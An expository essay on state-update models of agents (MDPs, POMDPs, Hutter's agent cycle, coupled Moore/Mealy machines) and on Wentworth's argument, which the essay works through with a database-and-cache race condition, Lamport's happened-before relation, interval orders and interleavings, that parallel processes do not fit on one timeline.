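# State-update models of agency and their limits in distributed and asynchronous systems

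## The agent-environment loop and its three assumptions

A state-update model of agency treats an agent and its surroundings as one system with a state. A fixed rule, which may involve chance, computes each state from the one before, and the states occur in a single numbered sequence of timesteps. Textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from reward) mostly describe agents this way, whether the agent is a thermostat or a chess program. John Wentworth (2022) named this pattern in *Against Time in Agent Models* and objected that it misdescribes agents whose parts run in parallel. The model makes three assumptions, and the scope of his objection depends on them.

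### The Markov decision process

The standard formal version is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is a finite set of states of the world and A is a finite set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. R(s, a) is the immediate reward the agent can expect for taking a in s, where a reward is a number that the agent tries to accumulate. The paper describes the MDP as a model of "an agent interacting synchronously with a world", and synchrony is an important assumption.

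Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, spell out the order of moves. At each timestep t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent receives the state Sₜ and selects an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and finds itself in a new state Sₜ₊₁. A run of the process is therefore a single line of symbols:

S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery has two charge levels, so S = {high, low}. At either level the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and at low charge it can also recharge. A search that begins at high charge leaves the charge high with probability α and reduces it to low with probability 1 − α. A search that begins at low charge drains the battery with probability 1 − β. The reward is then −3, and somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge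 it.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto prefer to read this as a restriction on what may count as a state. If a battery that ran flat yesterday drains faster today, then "high" and "low" do not meet this restriction, and the modeller has to include in the state the fact that the battery ran flat.

The definition doesn't fix how long a step lasts. Sutton and Barto allow steps to be any successive stages of deciding and acting, and one step of the can-collecting robot is a whole stretch of searching. The definition also allows for idle agents. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) notes in a footnote that one may assume an action at every timestep without loss of generality, since doing nothing can be one of the actions.

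Often the agent cannot see which state the world is in. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, therefore adds a set Ω of possible observations and a function O that gives their probabilities. After the agent takes action a and the world moves to state s′, the agent receives observation o with probability O(s′, a, o). Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the observation could depend on the earlier state instead. This would add no expressive power, because a modeller can convert either version into the other by enlarging the set of states. Modellers often handle differences in timing this way.

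### Two machines taking turns

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) starts from the exchange of signals rather than from states. His agent model underlies AIXI, a theoretical agent meant to act optimally in any computable environment, which no computer can run exactly. Agent and environment interact in cycles k = 1, 2, 3, …. In cycle k, the agent's policy p picks an action yₖ based on the history so far, y₁x₁ … yₖ₋₁xₖ₋₁. The environment q then uses that history and yₖ to produce a perception xₖ, which consists of a reward and an ordinary observation.

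To make this concrete Hutter turns both sides into Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The two machines share two tapes. On one, p writes and q reads; on the other, q writes and p reads. Each machine also has work tapes that the other cannot touch. Within a cycle the order is strict:

1. p writes yₖ.
2. q reads yₖ.
3. q writes xₖ.
4. p reads xₖ, and cycle k + 1 begins.

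The reading head on a shared tape must stay behind the writing head, so neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it. Each machine waits for the other, however long the other takes to compute, and the waiting time does not appear in the string y₁x₁y₂x₂…. Hutter regards it as a strength that the theory measures how many cycles an agent needs to learn something, not how much computation each cycle takes.

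Hutter says that a strictly alternating model can simulate games in which two players move at once if the agent's latest action, yₖ, is withheld from the environment until the agent has received xₖ. The moves are still sequential, but the probability of xₖ does not depend on yₖ.

This model has no set S and no Markov condition, but it still follows the state-update pattern, because the contents of the tapes, the positions of the heads and the internal condition of each machine together determine everything that happens next. For the general theory, Hutter uses the space of complete histories as his state space, and a history grows by one action and one perception per cycle according to a rule.

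### One map on a joint state

In an MDP the states are states of the world, and the agent seems to stand outside them. To get a single system, one has to also write down the agent's state and combine it with the world's.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, do this with two small machines. The agent has a state x, a readout function r that turns x into an action, and an update function u that computes a new x from the old one and a sensor reading s. Automata theorists call this a Moore machine. The environment has a state y and a single function e, which takes y and the agent's action and returns both a new state y′ and a reading s; this is a Mealy machine. Coupled together, they form a system whose state is the pair (x, y) and whose update function is

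h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

In each step, the agent acts, the environment reacts, and then the agent takes in the result. The right-hand side combines these three events into a single function of the old x and the old y, so it doesn't show their order.

A thermostat and a room show the machinery at work. Let the thermostat's state be "on" or "off", and let its action be to run the heater or not. With the heater running the room warms by 2 °C per step, and without it the room cools by 1 °C. The sensor reports the new temperature. The thermostat switches on at a reading of 20 °C or below, switches off at 23 °C or above, and otherwise stays as it is. From a start at 21 °C with the heater off, three steps look like this:

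| Timestep | State before | Heater | Room moves to | Reading | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (off, 21) | off | 20 °C | 20 | (on, 20) |
| 2 | (on, 20) | on | 22 °C | 22 | (on, 22) |
| 3 | (on, 22) | on | 24 °C | 24 | (off, 24) |

The room then cools through 23 and 22 to 21 °C, and after six steps the pair is back at its starting value.

The order of moves within a step changes a model's numbers but not its form. Virgo and colleagues call their order a modelling choice, and other writers choose differently. In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026), the agent and environment move at the same time, each responding to the other's previous value. Under that order the same thermostat goes from (off, 21) to (off, 20), then to (on, 19), then to (on, 21). The heater always responds one step late, so the room swings between 19 and 25 °C instead of between 20 and 24. In *A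 Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) have the robot's brain take in its observation first, and the world then responds to the resulting command. Their model is also a single map on pairs of states, and they note that a starting pair therefore has exactly one future trajectory.

Synchrony is built into the modelling tools. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) states that "Moore machines are made to be coupled synchronously", and in its simplest coupling two machines run side by side without interacting, each updating once per step.

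An agent that is part of its environment, as real agents are, can still be as much a state-update agent as Hutter's. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models the agent as an automaton that occupies part of the environment's state space, and the environment's transition rule carries out the automaton's computation. This removes the separation between agent and environment, but the agent still repeatedly takes an input, produces an output and updates its internal state, and the world around it still has one state and one rule.

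### The three assumptions

The coupled map h rests on three separate assumptions.

**A global state exists.** At any moment, one value describes every part of the system. For the thermostat and the room, this value is the pair (x, y).

**All parts update together by one function.** In each step, the function computes every part's new value from the old joint state. A part's new value may be the same as its old one, as the thermostat's is in step 2, but the function still computes it.

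**The moments form one numbered sequence.** They are numbered 0, 1 and so on, and all the parts share the numbering. In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth explicitly make a similar assumption that time points are totally ordered, so that of any two points one comes first, and that every point has a next one. The points need not be equally spaced.

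The three assumptions are easy to confuse because the common models satisfy all of them. A model built from differential equations satisfies the first but not the third. *Exploring the Landscapes of "Computing"* (2020) models an agent and its environment as two coupled systems of differential equations, in which the environment's state affects the agent through observations and the agent's state affects the environment through controls. There is a joint state at every instant, but there is no next instant, because another instant lies between any two. Suppose a room at 20 °C loses heat to a street at 10 °C, at a rate of a tenth of the temperature difference per minute. Its temperature after t minutes is 10 + 10e^(−0.1t), which gives 16.1 °C after five minutes and 13.7 °C after ten. Someone who measures the temperature once a minute can describe the cooling with a step rule that multiplies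 the difference by about 0.905 each time. Someone who measures every second gets a different but equally correct rule, because the size of the step depends on when the observer measures.

Continuous-time models still have a transition rule, though. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo (2018) insists in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that continuous-time POMDPs differ from environments that continue whether or not the agent has acted.

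The second assumption can fail while the other two hold. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell computes its value from its neighbours' values. In one with only two cells, each copies the other, and the grid starts at (0, 1). If both cells update together, the grid alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever. If they update one at a time, the grid becomes (1, 1) when the left cell goes first and (0, 0) when the right cell goes first, and then never changes again. The one-at-a-time grid has a definite state after each numbered step, but the state (0, 1) does not determine the next state. Something outside the grid, which computer scientists call a scheduler, has to choose which cell updates. A modeller can include the scheduler in the description by adding a marker for whose turn it is or by drawing the next cell at random. This restores a rule for the next state, but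 the cells still don't change together.

The assumptions are not fully independent, however. If all parts share one numbering of steps and each part has a value at each step, then the list of those values is a global state, so the third assumption implies the first. The reverse fails because the differential equation has a global state but no shared numbering of steps. A synchronous update, as defined here, needs both assumptions, because "together" means at the same step and "old values" means the values at the step before. A modeller who gives up the shared numbering therefore loses more than one who gives up only synchronous updates.

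### Why partial observation is a different matter

Since the 1960s, the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) has allowed for agents that can't see the whole state of the world. But a POMDP still assumes that this global state exists, so it doesn't resolve worries about that assumption.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines a POMDP with a set of states, a transition function and a separate observation function o, which gives what the agent observes in each state. If o is the identity, the agent sees everything and the process is an ordinary MDP. If o gives the same observation in every state, the agent sees nothing useful. Between these extremes, o can limit what the agent sees to any degree without changing the states or the transition function.

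In a POMDP, the agent gains a second update rule, for its beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate it with four cells in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three cells look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent with no room to move stays where it is. Suppose the agent at first gives each of the three ordinary cells a probability of one third, then moves east and does not see the goal. It first applies the transition function to its probabilities, which gives 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. It then sets the goal's probability to zero, since it would have noticed the goal, and rescales the rest, which gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so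 the agent is now fairly confident that it is in the last cell.

This list of probabilities is a belief state, which describes the agent's belief about which state the world is in at that step. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, generalises the idea to an information state Iₜ, any summary of the agent's past actions and observations that keeps all the relevant information. It obeys Iₜ = τ(Iₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁), where τ is a deterministic update function. The agent's beliefs therefore follow their own state-update process, in step with the world's.

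That paper hints at a problem only in a footnote. When observations or actions arrive late, belief states over the present state of the world are not sufficient. The complete history still is, so the model keeps its form, but the agent must then track the observations and actions still in transit as well as the state of the world.

### What modellers gain

The three assumptions would not have lasted if they were only a habit. They make a certain kind of calculation possible. Let v(s) be the total future reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows a policy π, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ below 1. Then

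v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) (r + γ v(s′)),

where p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward r. This is the Bellman equation. It replaces a sum over an endless future with a relation between each state and its possible successors, and in a finite MDP with γ below 1 it has exactly one solution. Sutton and Barto give a small grid in which an agent steps north, south, east or west at random, with γ = 0.9. The central square has the value 0.7, and its neighbours have the values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. No reward falls due on leaving the centre, so its value should be 0.9 times the average of the four. The average is 0.75 and the product 0.675, which rounds to 0.7.

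That line of algebra relies on all three assumptions. The value v is a function of a global state, the probabilities p come from a single rule, and the step from s to s′ requires a next moment. The Markov property allows it to omit everything that happened before s.

In the same way, guarantees over unlimited time become easy to prove. Virgo and colleagues say that an agent regulates a system if there is a non-empty set of acceptable joint states that the update function never leaves. Their example of an acceptable range is a room between 19 and 25 °C. The thermostat above cycles through six joint states that form such a set, since each leads to another of the six and all lie between 20 and 24 °C. Checking one step from each state is therefore enough to prove that the room stays within the acceptable range for ever.

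The loop also has a definite moment of choice. In Hutter's cycle, the agent settles on yₖ after xₖ₋₁ and before xₖ, and the environment does nothing in between. The question "What should the agent do now?" is clear because "now" refers to one history and one set of options. Poole and Mackworth also rely on a definite moment of choice when they require an agent's command at time t to depend only on what it has perceived up to and including t. That set of percepts is definite because the time points are linearly ordered.

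### Orders, graphs and blankets

Events can be ordered totally or partially. In a **total order**, such as the timesteps 0, 1, 2, one of any two different items comes first. In a **partial order**, it is still true that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c, but some pairs may have no order. When someone gets dressed, for example, socks go on before shoes and the shirt before the jacket, but either the socks or the shirt can go on first. "Unordered" cannot mean "at the same time", because if a happens at the same time as b, and b at the same time as c, then a happens at the same time as c. The shirt has no fixed order relative to the socks or the shoes, yet the socks go on before the shoes.

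A **directed acyclic graph**, or DAG, is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting node. Every DAG defines a partial order in which a precedes b if a path of arrows runs from a to b. The thermostat and the room affect each other, but at different times, so their interaction can be drawn as a DAG with a separate node for each variable at each step. All the arrows then point forward in time.

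A **causal model** is a DAG with a rule for each node that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it, plus independent noise. Suppose a room's temperature is 15 °C, plus 6 if the heater is on, minus 4 if the window is open, plus noise, and a thermometer shows the temperature with a small error. With the heater on and the window open, the model predicts about 17 °C. It also predicts what happens when someone interferes. Holding a match to the thermometer changes the reading but not the room's temperature, while opening the window changes both.

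In this example, anyone who knows the room's true temperature learns nothing more about the reading from knowing whether the heater is on or the window is open. A set of variables that separates others in this way is a **Markov blanket**. Once its values are known, the variables on one side are independent of those on the other.

The agent-environment loop, drawn out over time, has two kinds of Markov blanket. The first is the joint state at step t, which separates everything earlier from everything later. This is the Markov property in graphical form. The second is the full record of actions and sensor readings. If the agent and environment start out independent, this record separates the agent's internal states from the states of the world, because neither can affect the other except through it. Only the first kind needs timesteps. Wentworth takes the second as the natural first definition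 of an agent's boundary in any causal graph, including those not laid out in steps, though he adds that this definition is not quite right.

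## Why parallel processes do not fit on one timeline

Wentworth's case against the state-update model starts from an ordinary bug in server software. A database field holds the value "foo". Two processes, each a running program that takes its own steps in order, use this field at about the same time. Both also write to a cache, a separate place that is supposed to hold a copy of the field's latest value. Process 1 changes the field to "bar" and then writes "bar" to the cache. Process 2 reads the field and then writes whatever it read to the cache. That makes four events:

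- **W**: process 1 writes "bar" to the database.
- **C₁**: process 1 writes "bar" to the cache.
- **R**: process 2 reads the database.
- **C₂**: process 2 writes the value it read to the cache.

Each process keeps to its own order, so W precedes C₁ and R precedes C₂. Nothing else coordinates the two processes, which leaves six possible orders:

| | Order of events | Process 2 reads | Cache ends as |
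|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W, C₁, R, C₂ | "bar" | "bar" |
| 2 | W, R, C₁, C₂ | "bar" | "bar" |
| 3 | W, R, C₂, C₁ | "bar" | "bar" |
| 4 | R, W, C₁, C₂ | "foo" | "foo" |
| 5 | R, W, C₂, C₁ | "foo" | "bar" |
| 6 | R, C₂, W, C₁ | "foo" | "bar" |

The database ends as "bar" in all six orders, so the cache is wrong only after order 4. In that order, process 2 reads "foo", process 1 updates the database and the cache, and process 2 then overwrites the new cache entry with the stale "foo". In orders 5 and 6, process 2 also reads "foo", but process 1 writes to the cache last, which corrects it. Programmers call this dependence on order a race condition. *A Model for Coherent Distributed Memory For Race Condition Detection* (2011) describes the symptom as a computation whose result differs from one execution to another.

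### The proof and its precursor

Wentworth argues from four premises, the last of them unstated. The steps within a process have a definite order. Nothing guarantees an order between steps of different processes. On a single timeline, if neither of two events comes before the other, they happen at the same time. And if two events both happen at the same time as a third, they happen at the same time as each other. His proof then takes three lines:

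1. Nothing guarantees that W comes before R or after it, so at best W and R happen at the same time.
2. Nothing guarantees that C₁ comes before R or after it, so at best C₁ and R happen at the same time.
3. But W comes before C₁, so W and C₁ cannot happen at the same time.

He concludes that time in such a system is a partial order, which can be represented by a DAG but not by a timeline. He extends this to agents because an agent and its environment are both spread out in space, with many things happening in parallel. Spatial spread isn't quite enough, because a shared clock signal can keep separate parts in step. The argument applies to agents in which nothing fixes the order of events across the parts.

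The proof rules out representing the processes by times that match the guaranteed order in both directions, so that one event has a lower number than another exactly when it must come first. The four events can still be given times that respect the order, for instance 1, 2, 3 and 4 for W, C₁, R and C₂. But the order cannot be read back from these numbers, because C₁ has a lower number than R even though it does not have to come before R.

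In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, Lamport (1978) required any system of clocks to give an event a lower number than any event it happened before. He noted that the converse could not also hold, because any two unordered events would then need the same number. In his counterexample, two successive events in one process are both unordered relative to an event in another. All three would need the same number, but the first condition requires the two successive events to have different numbers.

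Lamport gave each process a counter that goes up between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the recipient moves its own counter past that number if it isn't already higher. If one event could have affected another, it therefore has the lower count, but a lower count doesn't show that an event could have affected a later one. A fixed ranking of the processes breaks ties, which produces a total order that all the computers in a network can agree on. Lamport used this order to decide whose turn it was to use a shared resource. Many other total orders would have worked equally well, and he pointed out that the events uniquely determine only the partial order.

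### When events can have times

The proof generalises. Events can have times that match their order (x's time is earlier than y's exactly when x comes before y) if and only if "neither before nor after" is transitive, meaning that if x is unordered relative to y, and y relative to z, then x is unordered relative to z.

If such times exist, "unordered" means "at the same time", which is transitive. Conversely, suppose the relation is transitive. Then the events fall into groups, where events in the same group are unordered relative to one another and events in different groups are always ordered. Take x and y from one group and z from another, with x before z. If z came before y, then x would come before y, which contradicts their being in the same group. So y also comes before z. The groups themselves are therefore ordered, and we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.

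Mathematicians call an order of this kind a weak order. Kierstead and Trotter (2000), in *Interval orders and dimension*, characterise weak orders by the one pattern they cannot contain, which is two ordered events and a third that is unordered relative to both. Wentworth's W, C₁ and R form this pattern, as do the socks, shoes and shirt of someone getting dressed. Koutny and Mikulski (2024), in *Quasi-stratified Order Semantics of Concurrency*, call the same orders stratified and treat each group as a step, a set of events that happen together before the next set begins.

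This is the event pattern of a synchronous machine. If a modeller forced the two processes into shared steps, W and R would happen in the first step and C₁ and C₂ in the second. That would exclude orders 1 and 6, in which one process finishes before the other starts. It would also leave the final contents of the cache undetermined. Since synchronous parts use each other's previous values, process 2 would read "foo", and in the second step one process would write "bar" to the cache while the other wrote "foo". The update function would need an extra rule for which value to keep.

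### Events that take time

The proof treats events as points in time, but real reads and writes have a duration, and two events that both overlap a third need not overlap each other. We can represent each event as an interval and say that one event is before another if its interval ends before the other's begins. Kierstead and Trotter give the intervals [2, 3], [4, 5] and [1, 6] as an example of this pattern. A slow read that lasts from time 1 to time 6 overlaps a database write from 2 to 3 and a cache write from 4 to 5, although the database write ends before the cache write starts. W, C₁ and R therefore fit on one timeline when events have durations, so Wentworth's three lines do not establish his conclusion.

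His example has a fourth event, however, and intervals cannot accommodate all four. Suppose they could. Then:

- W ends before C₁ begins, because W comes before C₁.
- C₁ begins no later than R ends, because R does not have to come before C₁.
- R ends before C₂ begins, because R comes before C₂.
- C₂ begins no later than W ends, because W does not have to come before C₂.

Put together, these give

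end of W < start of C₁ ≤ end of R < start of C₂ ≤ end of W,

so W would have to end before it ends. The conclusion is right, but it takes all four events to prove it.

Orders that intervals can represent are called interval orders. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that a partial order is an interval order if and only if it does not contain two chains of two elements each, with no order between the chains. Hazewinkel's encyclopedia entry *Interval order* writes this pattern as **2** + **2**. Any two processes contain it if each takes at least two steps and nothing coordinates them.

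### What a program guarantees and what happens in a run

The order discussed so far is the one that holds in every run of the program. The forbidden pattern cannot occur in the order of events in a single run. Koutny and Mikulski repeat an observation, which they credit to Wiener, that any execution a single observer can watch is an interval order. They add an argument about messages. Suppose that in one run activity a finishes before b starts, and c finishes before d starts, but a does not finish before d starts and c does not finish before b starts. Then d could send a message that reaches a while a is still going on, and b could send one that reaches c while c is still going on. The message from d would arrive before a ends, a ends before b sends its message, that message would arrive before c ends, and c ends before d sends anything. So d's message would arrive before d had sent it.

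Real hardware can record such an interval order. *Global Clock, Physical Time Order and Pending Period Analysis in Multiprocessor Systems* (Chen, Chen and Hu, 2009) gives every memory operation a start and end time on a global clock, and treats two operations as ordered when their periods do not overlap. The paper proves that this order never conflicts with the logical orders derived from Lamport's relation.

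Wentworth's two unconnected chains therefore describe many runs at once. In *Structured Concurrency Semantics for Series-Parallel Orders* (2026), Koutny and Mikulski distinguish a specification, which is a set of constraints on order, from the possibly very many executions that satisfy it. The proof shows that no timeline represents the specification. One could still defend timelines by arguing that each run has one and that a modeller can list them all.

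Lamport's own relation belongs to the single run, but it tracks influence rather than clock time. "Happened before", written →, is the smallest relation that obeys three rules:

1. If a and b are events in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport interprets a → b (a happened before b) as meaning that a could have causally affected b. In his later notes on the paper, he traces the idea to special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first but agree on which events could have influenced which. Unlike relativity, the paper's definition counts only messages that processes actually send, not those they could have sent.

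What the relation looks like in the cache example depends on what counts as a process. If only processes 1 and 2 count, they never exchange a message, so W → C₁ and R → C₂ and every other pair is concurrent. But Lamport observes that a single computer's memory units can count as processes too. The database and the cache then each have their own sequence of events, and reads and writes are messages to them. Suppose that each handles one request at a time, which some hardware does not do, and that processes 1 and 2 wait for a reply before moving on. In every run the database then puts W and R in some order, and the cache does the same with C₁ and C₂. These two choices give four possible orders:

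| Database handles first | Cache handles first | Happened-before order | Orders from the earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | C₁ | W; then R and C₁, concurrent; then C₂ | 1 and 2 |
| W | C₂ | W, R, C₂, C₁ | 3 |
| R | C₁ | R, W, C₁, C₂ | 4 |
| R | C₂ | R; then W and C₂, concurrent; then C₁ | 5 and 6 |

Two accesses conflict if they use the same memory location and at least one of them is a write. Chen and colleagues point out that the order of the two accesses in every conflicting pair determines the result of a run.

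All four of these orders are weak orders, so in Wentworth's example a modeller can number the events of any one run without adding or losing any information about their order. This does not hold in general. If the two processes used different database fields and different caches, no memory unit would connect them, and the happened-before order of a single run would again consist of two unconnected chains. The events would still have occurred at particular times, but those times would also order events that had no influence on each other.

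Race-detection software has to ignore the memory's own ordering. *Efficient Timestamping for Sampling-based Race Detection* (2025) defines a data race as a conflicting pair of events that happened-before does not order. If happened-before included the order in which the database handled W and R, every conflicting pair would be ordered and no program would have a race. Without that ordering, W and R form one race and C₁ and C₂ another. *Dynamic Race Prediction in Linear Time* (2017) counts one run as a correct reordering of another if each process takes the same steps in the same order, possibly stopping early, and every read sees the same write as before. Order 4 is a correct reordering of order 6, so someone who observed only order 6, where the cache ends up right, could still discover the bug by inferring that order 4 is possible.

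A partial order cannot express the usual repair, a mutex, which is a lock that only one process can hold at a time. *Elements of Concurrency* (Teodorescu, 2026) describes the effect of a mutex on two pieces of work x and y as "x before y or y before x". If each process holds the same lock throughout its two steps, only orders 1 and 6 remain, and both leave the cache correct. Yet the only orderings that hold in every run are still W before C₁ and R before C₂, as they were without the lock. A DAG of guaranteed order is therefore identical for the broken program and the repaired one.

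The DAG cannot express "either order, but no mixing", so it is not general enough for this purpose, although Wentworth calls it the "most general" structure for such relationships. *Structure of concurrency* (Janicki and Koutny, 1993) had already argued that causal order is only one of the features that a set of related executions shares.

### From a partial order to a causal model

Wentworth goes further and lists "causal model" as another name for his DAG. An arrow in a causal model means that one value helps to determine another, whereas an arrow from W to C₁ in the graph of guaranteed order means that W comes first. Some works, such as *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties* (2019), call causal models structural equation models.

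In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang objected that a race cannot be represented after this change of meaning. The function at each node takes only its parents' values and independent noise as inputs. Neither depends on the order in which operations happen, but in the cache example, the order changes what process 2 reads. Lang thought this also undermined the proposed boundary between agent and environment, since nodes on either side could read what the other side had written.

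The cache example supports him, at least for the graph as drawn, which has an arrow from W to C₁ and another from R to C₂. Without an arrow from W to R, process 1's write could not affect what process 2 reads, but in orders 1 to 3 it does. With such an arrow and a fixed function, process 2 would read "bar" every time. A modeller could use one coin toss to decide what process 2 reads and another to decide which process writes to the cache last, but the coins would have to be linked, because a process that gets to the database first also tends to get to the cache first. If the six orders are equally likely, process 2 reads "foo" in half of them and writes last in half of them, so independent coins would break the cache a quarter of the time instead of the correct one sixth.

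Parallel processes are even harder to fit on one timeline when each can influence the other. Suppose process 1 reads y to compute x, while process 2 reads x to compute y. Whichever process finishes first affects the other through the value it computed. No single run contains a loop, but a graph with arrows for both possible orders does, so it is not a DAG.

Lang later added an edit withdrawing his claim that the post was mistaken. He now thought that he had probably misunderstood it, and that Wentworth probably did mean a causal model whose noise is independent of everything else in it, but without proposing how to build one. There are at least two ways to build such a model.

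One way to represent parallel processes is to draw a separate graph for each run, with an arrow from each write to the reads that saw it. Each graph is then a directed acyclic graph (DAG). But a single graph doesn't show what would have happened if one process had been slower, because the change in timing might have produced a different graph. Event structures, a formalism from concurrency theory, combine the alternatives in one object by adding a conflict relation between events that cannot both occur.

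Crafa and Russo (2013), in *Causality in concurrent systems*, illustrate event structures with two trains that start from station A. One goes to B and then C, the other goes to C and then B, and both need the single track between B and C. The trains make four journeys in total, but the event structure has six events, because "train 1 uses the track first" and "train 1 uses the track second" are separate events with different histories. In the same way, reading "foo" and reading "bar" would become two conflicting events, and everything that depends on the read would split as well. Crafa and Russo warn that such models grow quickly. They also point out that "causality" in this field means only dependence or precedence, not the production of an effect, and that computer scientists could say "dependence" instead without losing anything. An event structure can represent the race, but its arrows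 lack the functions that a causal model uses to predict the result of an intervention.

The alternative is to make timing a variable, T, whose value is whichever of the six orders occurs. Both the value that process 2 reads and the final contents of the cache then depend on T. Every function is fixed and the noise can be independent, so Lang's objection no longer applies. We can also sensibly say that the order of events caused the bad cache entry, since all four events occur in every run and their order distinguishes the bad run from the good ones. *(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems* (2016) mentions an existing method with an "ordering condition", which tests whether the order of certain events was a cause of an effect.

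*Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2025) uses equations that map the behaviour of the inputs over time to the behaviour of the other variables over time. Its models allow loops, so they can represent processes that influence each other.

Both versions bring back some of what the DAG was meant to remove. The values of T are total orders of all the events, so T is a list of timelines. A more local version has one variable for which process reaches the database first and another for which reaches the cache first, but these variables are linked like the two coins, and the model needs a source for that link. One option is to give every step its own independent random delay and add up the delays within each process. Process 2 then reads "bar" if the total for W is smaller than the total for R. This is an ordinary causal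 model with independent noise, of the kind Lang's edit attributes to Wentworth, but the totals are comparable only if they are measured from the same starting moment on the same scale.

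## Whether listing every possible order restores the timeline

A defender of the state-update model can accept Wentworth's proof and still keep the timeline. The proof shows that no single sequence represents every run of two uncoordinated processes, but a model can give each run its own sequence. Such a model keeps the global state and the numbered steps, and gives up only the requirement that all parts change together. A scheduler chooses which part moves next. Computer scientists call a sequence an **interleaving** if it contains all the events of a run and keeps each process's events in their original order. The cache example has six interleavings.

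### One machine with several possible next steps

Lamport, who introduced the happened-before relation, is also a leading advocate of this defence. His *Computation and State Machines* (2008) defines a state machine by a set of states, a set of initial states and a next-state relation N, which contains the pair (s, t) if the machine can go from s to t. For processes that exchange messages, a state consists of every process's local state plus the messages in transit. N combines a relation for each process, whose steps change only that process's local state and the messages in transit, with a relation for what the network does by itself, such as losing a message.

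In the cache example, the state must include the database field, the cache, the value that process 2 has read and each process's place in its program. If the cache starts as "foo", the machine can reach 14 states. The initial state has two possible successors, one for W and one for R. The six interleavings are six paths through these states, and they end in three different states, one with the stale "foo" in the cache. A modeller who wants a function instead of a relation can treat the scheduler's choice as an input, since the present state and that choice together determine the next state.

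The numbering of states in such a model doesn't measure elapsed time. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) warns that a microsecond might pass between one state and the next, and a day before the state after that. He also allows stuttering steps, in which none of the program's variables changes.

Another of his papers, *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems*, claims, without trying to justify it, that a sequence of states and atomic operations can represent the behaviour of every discrete system. The method can at least handle complicated ones. Yodaiken (2016), in *State machines for large scale computer software and systems*, specifies and verifies Paxos, an algorithm by which computers in a network agree on a value. The specification uses a class of recursive functions, which the paper shows are another way to represent deterministic state machines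 and their products.

### Building the order into the system

Sometimes the processes themselves construct the single sequence, so it is more than a modeller's description. They can do this with Lamport's logical clocks, which are counters that give each event a higher number than any event that happened before it.

Suppose two processes each hold a copy of a colour setting. Process 1 issues the command "set it to red" and process 2 issues "set it to blue" before either receives the other's command. If each process applied its own command first and the other's on arrival, process 1 would end with blue and process 2 with red. Now suppose each command carries its sender's count, both counts are 1, and process 1's command goes first in a tie. Both processes then apply red followed by blue. Process 2 has to hold back its own command until it has received every command from process 1 with a count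 of 1 or less.

Lamport's 1978 paper describes the general method. The designer defines a state machine by choosing a set of commands, a set of states and a function that maps a command and a state to a new state. Every process runs its own copy of the machine and applies all the commands in the agreed order. Lamport later wrote that the paper was about implementing such machines, but that he had rarely met a reader who knew it mentioned them.

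The agreed order is partly a convention. If ties went to process 2, both copies would end up red. To follow this order, processes must wait for one another, and in this simple version of the protocol, one failed process stops all the rest. In systems that run no such protocol, interleavings exist only in the model.

The scheduler in the model usually isn't a component of the system either. Lamport considers a central process that grants requests in the order they arrive. Process 1 sends it a request and then sends a message to process 2, which reads the message and sends its own request to the central process. Process 2's request can arrive first, so the central process may grant it first even though process 1's request happened before it.

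### What the full list preserves

A linear extension of a partial order is a total order of the same events that keeps all the partial order's orderings. By a standard theorem, every partial order is the intersection of its linear extensions, meaning that a comes before b in the partial order exactly when a comes before b in every linear extension.

The proof is short for finitely many events. If a comes before b in the partial order, it comes before b in every linear extension. If the partial order leaves a and b unordered, we can build an extension that puts a before b by listing the events that must precede a, then a, then the remaining events, with each group in a permitted order. Since b does not have to precede a, it falls in the last group. Swapping a and b in this construction gives an extension that puts b before a.

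In the cache example, W comes before C₁ and R before C₂ in all six interleavings, and every other pair occurs both ways round. C₁ precedes R only in order 1, and C₂ precedes W only in order 6. The six sequences therefore contain all the information in Wentworth's DAG, and a set of sequences can contain more. For example, the locked program's list (orders 1 and 6) differs from the broken program's, although both programs have the same DAG.

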